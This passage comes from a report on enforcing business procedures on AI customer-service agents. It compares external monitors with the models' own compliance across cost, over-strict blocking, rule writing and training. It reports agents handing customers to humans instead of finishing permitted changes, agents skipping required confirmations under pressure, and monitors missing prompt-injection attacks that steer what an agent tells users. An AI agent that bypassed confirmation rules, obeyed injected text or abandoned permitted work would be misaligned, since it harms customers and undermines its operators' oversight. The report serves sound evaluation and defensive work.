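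Fixed code can also be too strict. Kang and colleagues report that on airline tasks that required a permitted change, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 43% of attempts without a guard and in 21% with ToolGuard, which checks calls with code written in advance. Anand and colleagues found that a monitor with poor labels can leave an agent worse off than no monitor.

An agent that can't act may also give up or hand the customer over. Sikaroudi found that in 11 of the 13 Haiku runs that only the standard agent solved, the Concordat agent had transferred the customer to a human after the customer kept refusing to confirm. Instructions were then added to the prompt saying that pushback is no reason for a transfer and that the agent should ask again. In the next trial, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent 11. That trial used gpt-4.1 instead of Haiku, so the new instructions may not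 fully explain the result.

PolicyGuide had the opposite problem in some runs, when the guide itself called for a transfer too soon. This explained 10 of the 18 failures that Kang and colleagues examined in one audit.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a task may leave a system in an inconsistent state. For instance, an agent might cancel a customer's old flight before the monitor blocks it from booking the new one. The developer has to decide in advance whether the software should undo the first step, call a human or let the agent finish.

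The systems differ widely in running time and cost. ContrAgent's checks take a fraction of a second, while Agent-C increased the average time per task for Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds. PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, which would come to $400,000 a year for a million calls like Guardian's. With Haiku, Concordat was slightly cheaper than the standard agent because it sends fewer tool descriptions to the model, but with gpt-4.1 it was about 11% more expensive because the conversations got longer.

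Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Connecting Concordat to the airline's tools took about 120 lines of code, but that covered a single rule with two states. On SOPBench, ContrAgent checked each call against between 38 and 65 rules. Elkoussy and Perez generated their rules automatically from correct runs of each procedure, but they note that in practice, experts in the field would have to write them.

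### The case for relying on the model

A monitor enforces a rule even when the result is absurd. Suppose a customer agrees to a new flight and then adds, "Please hurry, my battery is at 1%." Under the booking protocol, that message cancels the confirmation, so the monitor blocks the change, and the phone dies before the agent can ask again. A human clerk would have made the change, and a good model might have too. The developer could add an exception for this case but can't foresee all the others.

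Monitors also miss violations that their designers didn't anticipate, such as the quarter of unsafe runs that ContrAgent failed to catch. A model that understands the purpose of a policy could refuse some of these requests. But the SOPBench agent given no rules stopped only 32% of forbidden requests, so general knowledge of what a bank or a hospital would allow was a poor substitute for the policy.

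**Rules about meaning** are a stronger reason to rely on models. No automaton can determine from a list of tool calls whether an agent has misled a customer about a refund or given bad medical advice. Xiao and colleagues encountered this limit when they tested the monitor ContrAgent on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the agent reads. ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, but in 82% of the attacks it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to influence what the agent wrote to its user. Only a model, either the agent itself or a second one that reads its messages, can enforce a rule against that.

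Models are also getting better at following protocols, and formal rules can help train them. Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B on 300 short examples, with a compliance score as half of the reward. On the full benchmark, its average compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775, its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%, and it needed about 9 calls per run instead of 50. Compliance also improved on procedures and tool names that had not appeared in training, so the model had learned more than a fixed sequence of calls. But it still failed a substantial share of the checks and never solved the procedures with branches inside nested loops. No one has shown that the same training works on a larger model.

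Native and external enforcement also work better together. The Concordat agent needed instructions on how to handle a customer who won't say yes, even though it could not make the change. An agent that understands the rule will ask for the missing confirmation instead of trying blocked calls or giving up, so the monitor intervenes less often.

As models improve, breaches will become rarer and harder to measure. A company would need about 3,000 conversations with impatient customers, all without a breach, to be 95% confident that its agent skips the confirmation in fewer than one in 1,000 such conversations. The pressure trial had 128 runs with one model and 50 with the other. A company that wants to drop its monitor because a new model seems reliable would therefore have to run a much larger test, and repeat it whenever the model changes.
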